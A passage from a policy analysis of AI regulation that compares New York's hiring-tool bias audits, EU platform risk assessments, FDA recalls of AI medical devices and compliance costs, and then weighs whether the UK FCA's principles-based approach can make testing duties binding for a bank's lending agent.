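In the earlier example, the bank approved 80% of borrowers in group A and 40% in group B, so group B's ratio would be 0.5. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in employment, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

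If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That can be misleading. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 candidates, and 40 of them are men, a woman has a quarter of a man's chance of an interview.

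### Why silence didn't prove a breach

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Their searches and later checks turned up 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published an audit.

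The study can't show that the 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool at all, may use one that it thinks the law doesn't cover, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it decided to keep private. An outsider can't tell these employers apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and because of it they could count only the firms that complied.

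The law's definition gives employers a lot of discretion over whether they are covered. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This is a rare sign of changed practice, though nobody knows whether the company's hiring became fairer.

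The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Those clients may have had a sound financial reason to stay silent. A $1,500 daily fine adds up to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer had a 3% chance of paying that, silence would cost it about $16,000 on average. If publishing a poor ratio would raise its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by 5 percentage points, publication would cost it $100,000 on average, about six times as much.

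### What the audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the first study's nine ratios in 386, because an audit counts towards the 53% even if only one of its ratios is low. Still, employers published more unfavourable results than the first study might suggest.

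The audits were often poor. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can greatly affect the results. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so women's selection rate is 0.9 times men's. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the true ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all, and 1.21, in women's favor, if it selected them all.

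Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they recognise is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Some auditors used artificial test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real records. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't show how the tool treats people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Pooling solves the small-sample problem, but an employer can then publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

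### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the agency.

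Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two complaints in the two years the comptroller examined. Even if the hotline had misdirected three out of four complaints, the true number would have been only about eight, in a city with millions of workers. The number is more likely low because job seekers rarely know that software rejected them, and even when they do, they can't tell whether the law covers it.

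The agency's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The main changes in 2026 were to the agency, not to the law's requirements. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that the mayor announced plans to add 71 posts to its 450 staff. The agency also proposed a rule that companies can't escape liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a bill that would let individuals and workers sue over unfair practices themselves.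 The city council's one new law on hiring tools, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), only orders a study of how the tools affect the city's own employees.

A December 2025 amendment to New York State's human rights law may matter more. It makes explicit that a practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). Courts in the state had mostly accepted this already. Employers now have a clearer reason to fix a biased tool, but also to avoid publishing a bad ratio.

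### Risk assessments by online platforms

The Digital Services Act uses "systemic risk" in a third sense, distinct from those in finance and the AI Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the law lists four categories of risk that platforms must assess, rather than giving a single definition. The categories include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. The duty to assess them applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

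These companies must assess their risks every year, and before launching any feature that could critically affect those risks, and must reduce the risks they find. Each year, an independent auditor, hired and paid by the company, checks whether it has met its obligations. The law, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes and a timetable. The company must then correct the problems and report what it did, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025).

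New York's problem of silence hardly arises here, because the European Commission decides which platforms are large enough and publishes a list, so a missing report would be easy to notice. But the reports are hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined reports from eight platforms, released between August 2024 and January 2025. There was no official method for assessing the risks, so each platform used its own, except that Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, shared one. If one platform rates its risk to elections "low" and another rates its own "medium", a reader can't tell which is safer.

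The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign and research organisations, reviewed the first reports in 2025. It complained that platforms focused on what users posted, said too little about how their own design spreads it, and gave few measurements of whether their safeguards worked. These organisations want stricter regulation, but the reports are public, so readers can check the complaint.

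The outside audits have more official guidance. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points to a separate EU regulation that covers methods, tests and evidence. Auditors still face a sampling problem like the bank's. If 1 post in 10,000 contains illegal threats, a random sample of 5,000 posts will contain none about 60% of the time. An auditor can search for likely threats instead, but then can't easily estimate how common threats are across the platform.

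Enforcement has changed at least one product. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. The duty to assess risks before release had an effect here because a regulator checked almost immediately.

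Other cases moved more slowly. In July 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of information about its own marketplace. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than two years after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The decision didn't cover X's risk assessment.

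### Medical devices before and after sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them, which is a stronger check than the AI Act's internal control. But for most devices, the maker only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how this can pass gaps in the evidence from one device to the next, because a new device can rely on its similarity to an older one that never had a thorough clinical test either.

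*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically 1.2 years after the FDA's decision. Makers had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices, but for only 13 of the 43 they recalled. They therefore recalled about 2.6% of the devices with a reported study and 7.5% of those without one.

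*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 devices from a slightly longer list of 950 to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed products out to please investors. They may also sell more units and look harder for faults. Recall figures can't separate these explanations.

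A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical performance was one of the strongest predictors of a recall. These findings don't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both run clinical studies and build better devices. But they are consistent with the idea that checks before sale work better when they require evidence from real use.

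Recalls are also an awkward measure of harm. The maker often fixes the software while the device stays in use, and the cohort study found that few devices had formally left the market. A recall can mean that the first check failed or that monitoring worked, and a maker that never monitors its product won't find the faults that lead to a recall.

To monitor medical devices, the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers and hospitals to report malfunctions and injuries. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines these reports for about 950 AI devices and concludes that the reporting system can't properly assess their safety. The system works better for a pump that breaks than for software that gradually becomes less accurate as patients change. If a program fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, perhaps nobody will learn of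 the program's mistake. The bank has the same problem when its agent rejects creditworthy people.

### What do binding duties cost?

Some of the best measurements of what a broad EU technology law costs firms come from the GDPR. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare how European customers' use of data changed after the law with how it changed among similar American customers. The comparison helps separate the law's effects from changes that happened everywhere. For example, if American firms' storage grew by 50% and European firms' by 11%, European storage would be 26% lower than expected, even though it had grown.

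The 26% figure is the study's estimate for storage. European firms' data processing fell by 15% on the same basis. The researchers calculate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Records of what firms did are better evidence than asking them how burdensome they found the law. But these records come from one cloud provider, and some of the reduction was presumably intended, since the GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data they don't need. The study also doesn't put a value on the extra privacy.

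Only forecasts exist for the AI Act. The most detailed is a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. It estimated that the main requirements would cost about €29,000 a year for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or 17% of its value. A firm without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

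The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, argued that same year that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. CEPS replied that its 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, and that only firms doing none of the required work already would face the full 17%. A bank already does much of this work, so its extra cost should be well below that. Both forecasts predate the final law, which added duties such as the assessment of fundamental rights, and neither was made with AI agents in mind.

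Most of these costs don't depend on how many customers a firm has. The CEPS figures imply that a lender would pay about €100,000 a year after setting up its system. That is about €3 per application for a lender with 30,600 applications a year, but €100 for one with 1,000, which might persuade a small lender to buy a finished agent or do without one.

### Which outcomes did the studies measure?

| Evidence | Compliance | Change in practice | Harm |
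|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Published audits and notices, but not breaches | One employer's account | Not measured |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Quality of published audits | Not measured | Not measured |
| New York comptroller | 32 companies' audits, and the agency's own work | Not measured | Not measured |
| *When Transparency Falls Short* | How platforms reported their risks | Not measured | Not measured |
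| TikTok case | Missing risk assessment | Rewards withdrawn | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues and the other recall studies | Not measured | Not measured | Recalls, an indirect sign |
| Demirer and colleagues | Not measured | Less data stored and processed | Not measured |

The last column is nearly empty and will be hard to fill. To learn whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, researchers would need hiring records from before and after July 2023 for employers in New York and similar employers elsewhere. The law doesn't require anyone to provide these records.

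### Why have the results been weak?

In New York, the narrow definition and employers' freedom to interpret it explain much of what happened. The AI Act's definition is broader and leaves less to interpretation. It covers credit assessment regardless of how much weight the bank gives the result. Providers that claim an exemption also have to register, so a regulator could at least find them, whereas New York's agency couldn't find employers that considered themselves exempt.

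Enforcement matters too, as the comptroller's review of the same 32 audits suggests. The agency found one problem where there may have been 17, which gives employers little reason to worry about the quality of their audits. More money would help only up to a point. Better-trained staff could reject an audit based on random numbers, but they couldn't punish an employer for a bad ratio because the law sets no minimum. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Illinois has instead banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. That law is too new to have produced much evidence.

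A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to establish. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors, three of whom produced over half of the reports, so the market is small, but that might be because few employers believe they need an audit. Even an excellent auditor could produce a poor audit under New York's rules, because the instructions are vague. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The supplier usually holds the model and its training data, and the law doesn't require the supplier to share them.

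Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on 473 factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

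That experiment found honest reporting, changed practice and reduced pollution under a law that had been binding all along. Pollution is easier to measure than bias, so the same reforms might achieve less for AI. They would still be worth trying in New York and under the Digital Services Act, where companies hire their own auditors. For credit scoring under the AI Act, only the authority's own inspections would serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat.

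## Can a principles-based regulator make lifecycle duties binding without a detailed rulebook?

The FCA has powers much like those that worked in Gujarat. It can demand a bank's records, appoint an outside expert at the bank's expense, and fine the bank if the expert finds a breach. But it has chosen not to write rules on when a bank must test its AI, and MPs and peers pressed it to explain its approach in 2026.

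### Why the FCA doesn't want rules for AI

FCA officials gave MPs their reasons in October 2025, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Rusu's main reason was speed. She said that if the FCA had written a rule, it could already be thinking of changing it. Her example was lending, which might once have seemed an obvious place to keep AI out, but the FCA had since seen many cases where AI left customers better off. A lender that used to reject people from a certain postcode might now see that an applicant there has a well-paid job.

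That is a good argument against banning AI from lending but a weaker one against making lenders test their AI, because those customers could still have got their loans under a duty to test.

Geale argued that a regulator with prescriptive rules will miss whatever the rules don't mention. He also said that supervisors don't need to read a model's code. They can ask what a product was supposed to do, what controls the firm has and what happened to its customers, as they would if human advisers had sold the product. They can also look at complaints, which should work fairly well for a chatbot that misleads people, but less well for the lending agent, since applicants it wrongly rejects may never suspect a mistake. Geale conceded that the FCA probably couldn't spot a rogue piece of data itself.

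Charlotte Clark, the FCA's director of cross-cutting policy and strategy, told a conference that relying on principles means the regulator does "not have to rewrite rules every time a new technology emerges", according to City AM's *FCA doubles down on AI testing over regulation*. She wanted to avoid additional legislation. Rusu was more cautious with MPs and would not rule out AI ever needing its own regulation.

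### What MPs asked for

The main recommendations of the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026) were that the FCA should publish guidance by the end of the year, the regulators should run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical. The Committee can't compel the regulators or the Treasury to act.

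The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all denied that they were waiting to see what happened (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The Treasury said that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology, and that it expected to make its first decisions on critical suppliers in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). Breeden pointed out that when the Bank and FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. But those responses don't settle MPs' main concern, which was that the rules did too little to prevent harm.

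The Committee had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI, according to Linklaters. The FCA met the deadline with its October examples of good and poor practice, but senior managers still have to work out what "reasonable steps" means for an AI agent.

### The Mills Review

The FCA had also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded in July that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Mills found that firms wanted to know how to apply the existing rules to AI, and that none argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime holds people accountable.

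The details are less reassuring. Mills describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant makes decisions using its recommendations. An approver authorises actions AI has prepared, and an observer watches AI act within set limits. Mills then estimates when each part of the framework comes under strain.

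| Part of the framework | Becomes harder to apply when the human is | Reaches a pressure point when the human is |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | An approver | An observer |
| Consumer Duty | An approver | An observer |
| Operational resilience, or keeping important services running | An operator | An approver |
| Regulatory perimeter, or which activities need FCA authorisation | A collaborator | A consultant |

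The two regimes that regulators cite most often remain workable the longest as AI systems gain autonomy. But the lending agent is already at the end of the autonomy scale, because it can approve loans of up to £20,000 alone while staff monitor the results. Mills thinks it will probably be difficult to show that a manager has meaningful control at that level. The other two parts of the framework, which cover shared suppliers and AI companies that the FCA doesn't authorise, become harder to apply much earlier on that scale.

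Mills helped build the Consumer Duty, so his good opinion of it is unsurprising. But he also recommended more than the FCA was asking for. He wanted a review of general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter, finished by early January 2027, and tests that continue after a system is in use. In the longer term, he thought the FCA should consider asking for more powers. It could seek stronger powers over critical suppliers, since its current powers over them cover only systemic problems. It could also seek to expand the designated activities regime, which lets it regulate a particular activity without authorising the whole company.

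Mills also wanted the FCA to be able to evaluate models itself instead of relying only on reports from firms and suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). The law firm expects the FCA to become more hands-on as a result. The FCA welcomed the review and called its principles-based approach critical to keeping pace with change.

### Where the government stands

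*FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that peers challenged the FCA in September over whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT. In his October evidence to MPs, Rathi accepted that the regulatory perimeter might eventually have to move, because tools that give only general information currently fall outside it. According to Legal 500, he considered this a question for society and Parliament. For now, he preferred to rely on the FCA's existing powers. Mills had described the new powers as a long-term step, so he and Rathi disagree more about timing than principle.

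The UK still had no general AI law or dedicated AI regulator when Mills reported. The government has instead been adding AI to other laws. It plans to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act and to cover incident reporting in its cybersecurity bill, but neither plan would require the bank to test its lending agent.

### Is a general duty really binding?

The regulators are right that a principle can have legal force by itself. The best proof is payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if a borrower falls ill or loses their job. British banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it. In 2010, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, told firms to judge old complaints against its general principles as well as its specific rules. The banks' trade body sued, arguing that a firm couldn't owe compensation under a principle if it had followed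 the specific rules on the same subject. The High Court rejected this argument in 2011, and firms later paid customers more than £38 billion.

So a bank couldn't defend its lending agent by pointing out that no rule mentions agents. The Consumer Duty's requirements to approve and review the loan product cover much of the lifecycle. But the insurance case also shows that a principle can take effect late, since the banks had sold many of those policies years earlier.

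The Duty is also hard to apply in advance. If the bank's bias test included only 50 people from a small group, an FCA supervisor might consider the test inadequate. The bank could reply that a prudent lender would have done the same, and they would have no published minimum to settle the disagreement.

An invented example shows how this weakens enforcement. Suppose 300 lenders don't test their AI properly. Under a specific rule, the FCA has enough staff to bring 30 cases a year and wins 90% of them. Cases under a general duty take three times as much work, so it can bring only 10 and wins 60%. With a fine of £5 million, the average yearly cost of not testing is:

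specific rule: 27/300 × £5 million = £450,000

general duty: 6/300 × £5 million = £100,000

If proper testing costs £300,000 a year, only the specific rule makes it worthwhile. But that rule covers only the problems its drafters foresaw. A rule on testing for bias wouldn't help if the agent split a £35,000 loan in two, but the bank's general duties might.

Oversight of model suppliers is a bigger gap. The FCA can hold a bank responsible for a faulty model, but it can't normally order the AI company that supplied it to test the model, explain an update or fix a fault. A UK bank has to negotiate for the help that the EU AI Act requires some suppliers to give.

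### Has anyone faced a penalty over AI?

As far as the public record shows, no UK financial regulator has fined a firm because of an AI system. In October 2025, Geale told the Treasury Committee that he wasn't aware of the FCA telling any firm that its management was inadequate for AI. He also knew of no completed enforcement action over the Consumer Duty's transparency requirements. He argued that enforcement is a poor measure of influence, because supervisors had persuaded banks to explain savings rates better without penalising anyone.

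Geale said the FCA had acted against a high-cost lender that didn't properly understand the "black box" behind its decisions, and that "I did not understand it" is no defence. The lender's system used an algorithm that was not necessarily AI, but the same reasoning would apply to the lending agent.

Two other cases are partial precedents. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls stopped part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order, which is the kind of technical limit that AI agents need. But the regulators relied on the UK's existing detailed rules on algorithmic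 trading as well as on principles.

The second case tested the Senior Managers Regime. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier, because he had relied too heavily on its assurance that it was ready. Many firms now rely on similar assurances about AI, so this case should worry their managers. But Abarca's fine came five years after the move, and an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year.

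### The lesson of 2008

British regulators have relied on principles before. By 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was promoting principles-based regulation as better than adding more and more rules. That September, savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had depended heavily on short-term borrowing. The FSA's own review found that it had not supervised the bank closely enough. In 2009, its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

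Julia Black, a law professor, traces this history in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) and emphasises that the approach depends on trust. The regulator has to trust firms to try to meet the principles, and firms have to trust the regulator not to punish reasonable mistakes. The financial crisis destroyed much of that trust. She also describes a paradox about enforcement. Principles lose credibility if nobody enforces them, but aggressive enforcement makes firms afraid to use their own judgement, and they demand detailed rules.

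That could easily happen with AI. If the FCA fined the bank heavily because its agent had split a loan, other banks would ask the regulator exactly which limits would have satisfied it, and the answers would soon start to look like a rulebook.

Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited complex mortgage investments in 2007, told the Treasury Committee that the discussion of AI gave him déjà vu. He hadn't understood the models he was auditing, and thought hardly anyone else in the bank had either. Hall replied that those models assumed mortgages in different places would rarely default together. When the mortgages did default together, the firms that lost most hadn't realised how much depended on that assumption. The ten lenders with one shared model could make the same mistake if each assumed the others would keep lending.

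Principles don't deserve all the blame for this. International rules on bank capital ran to hundreds of pages and still treated many of the risky mortgage investments as safe. The United States had more detailed rules than Britain and had a crisis too. A general duty needs supervisors who check what firms are doing and are willing to challenge profitable ones. The UK has since added personal accountability for senior managers, which gives its principles more force than they had in 2007.

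### Start with a broad duty and make it more specific

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, recommends that governments first require developers of the most capable AI models to follow broad safety principles, closely monitor how they do so, and quickly build expertise in the regulator. As the regulator learned which practices worked, it would probably turn more of them into specific rules. The paper bases this approach on the view that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices.

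The FCA could make lifecycle duties binding without a new Act of Parliament, because it can already make binding rules for the firms it authorises, provided it first consults and analyses the costs and benefits. It could start with a one-sentence rule such as "A firm must test any AI system that makes significant decisions about retail customers, before use and after any material change, and keep the results." That would be a binding lifecycle duty that lets the firm choose how to test.

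At first, the bank would choose its own tests for the lending agent and show them to the FCA. After two years, the FCA might find that lenders with a cap on each customer's total borrowing had fewer problems. It could then require the cap but leave the rest of the duty general.

Algorithmic trading provides a precedent for binding lifecycle duties. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm in the UK have had to test their algorithms before using them, review their controls every year, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. UK financial regulation is therefore less neutral about technology than its defenders suggest.

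The middle step, close supervision, is the difficult one. Schuett and colleagues had a handful of AI developers in mind, whereas the FCA regulates about 50,000 firms. If the regulator can't watch them closely enough to learn what works, the duty will stay vague. It could start with the largest users of AI, but it would then learn little about small lenders.

### Let the bank write its own rules

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982. Each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. For the lending agent, the bank's rules might require it to have a person approve loans above £20,000, retest the agent within a week of any model update, and pause it if more than 1 in 1,000 applications goes seriously wrong. If a manager skipped a retest, the FCA could act on the broken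 rule without having to argue about what a prudent lender would have done.

California's law on frontier AI partly takes this approach by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the state doesn't approve the frameworks first, so a developer can write one that is easy to meet.

If 1,000 lenders each submitted rules that took a specialist five days to check, the FCA would need about 23 full-time specialists to approve them. If the lenders revised their rules four times a year to keep up with their suppliers, it would need about 90. An overworked regulator would probably start approving standard documents written by consultants, and a bank's lawyers would still know more about the agent than the official checking its rules.

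### License private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a different way to get expertise. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private companies to regulate AI. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these private regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that didn't achieve the required outcomes.

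Under this system, the bank might choose a regulator that connects directly to the lending agent's logs and checks every payment. Another bank might choose one that sends in a team each month. If the first method caught more errors at a lower cost, more banks would switch to it.

But a bank might also switch to the least strict regulator. Before 2008, companies that issued mortgage investments paid the rating agencies that judged them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later failed. Random assignment reduced this problem in Gujarat, but it would remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the government could measure outcomes. It could count unauthorised payments but would struggle to count creditworthy people the agent had rejected.

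### Require reports and outside tests

Compulsory incident reporting would be less demanding for the bank, which would only have to tell the FCA about serious failures and near misses, as the FCA already plans.

A firm is less likely to report candidly to a regulator that can fine it. American aviation partly solves this by sending voluntary safety reports to NASA, which removes the names, while a separate agency enforces the rules. The FCA would both collect the reports and enforce the rules. Reports also cover only problems that somebody noticed, so they would reveal little about bias.

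Outside tests could find some of the problems that firms miss. For high-impact uses such as credit, an independent tester could run the lending agent on applications that the bank has never seen. The FCA already has a similar power in individual cases. It can require a report from an independent expert, called a skilled person, and can appoint that expert itself. A general requirement would make outside tests routine, so they would not depend on a supervisor first becoming suspicious.

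The tester's report could go out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model, and customers and managers might trust a certificate for an agent that no longer existed. Testing every update would be safer but expensive, and it could delay security fixes. The law would also have to define "high-impact", and New York's experience suggests that some firms would decide the definition didn't cover them.

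### Set firm limits

Some critics think all these designs focus too much on procedure. *Against AI Half Measures* argues that transparency, audits, bias reduction and ethical principles are useful but insufficient, because a company can adopt all of them and still use AI in a way that harms people. It argues that the law also needs firm limits on what companies may build and do.

For the lending agent, Parliament could ban credit refusals without human review, or ban lenders from using certain kinds of data. Geale and MPs discussed a similar question about insurers that might raise the price of life insurance when a customer walks less. Geale said some cases of people losing access to insurance would be questions of social policy. Even if a test shows how many customers would pay more, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

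A principles-based regulator can enforce firm limits. Since 2015, the FCA has capped the cost of payday loans. Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8% of the amount borrowed per day, so someone who borrows £100 for 30 days and repays on time pays at most £24. The total cost can never exceed the original loan. The cap applies whether a person, a simple formula or an AI agent sets the price, so the FCA didn't have to rewrite it when the technology changed. This suggests that specific rules don't necessarily go out of date.

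Limits work less well where harm depends on the circumstances. If every refusal needed human review, the bank might hire people to click "confirm" hundreds of times a day. A legal ban on AI in credit decisions would also stop the agent from approving people whom older methods had unfairly turned away.

### The case against new rules

The professional body for financial advisers thinks good governance can deal with AI's risks without AI-specific regulation, according to CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*. AI is changing faster than regulators usually act. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. A rule that named particular tests or types of model could be obsolete before it took effect, but a duty to retest after a material change would become more useful as changes became more frequent.

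Cost is a stronger objection, especially for small lenders, which have few applications to spread it over. The regulator could exempt them, but their customers may need as much protection as those of larger lenders.

Small lenders might also respond to costly rules by buying the same ready-made agent from a large supplier that had already paid for the tests. That would be sensible for each lender and could make it safer, but it would increase the risk that they all stop lending at once, which could make the whole system more fragile.

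It would help if lenders using the same model shared the cost of testing it. If a thorough outside test costs £40,000, ten lenders could pay £4,000 each and then test only the instructions and tools they had each added. But the supplier would have to give the tester access and tell every lender when the model changed. The FCA can't make an ordinary AI company do that, so it would need the supplier's agreement or new powers.
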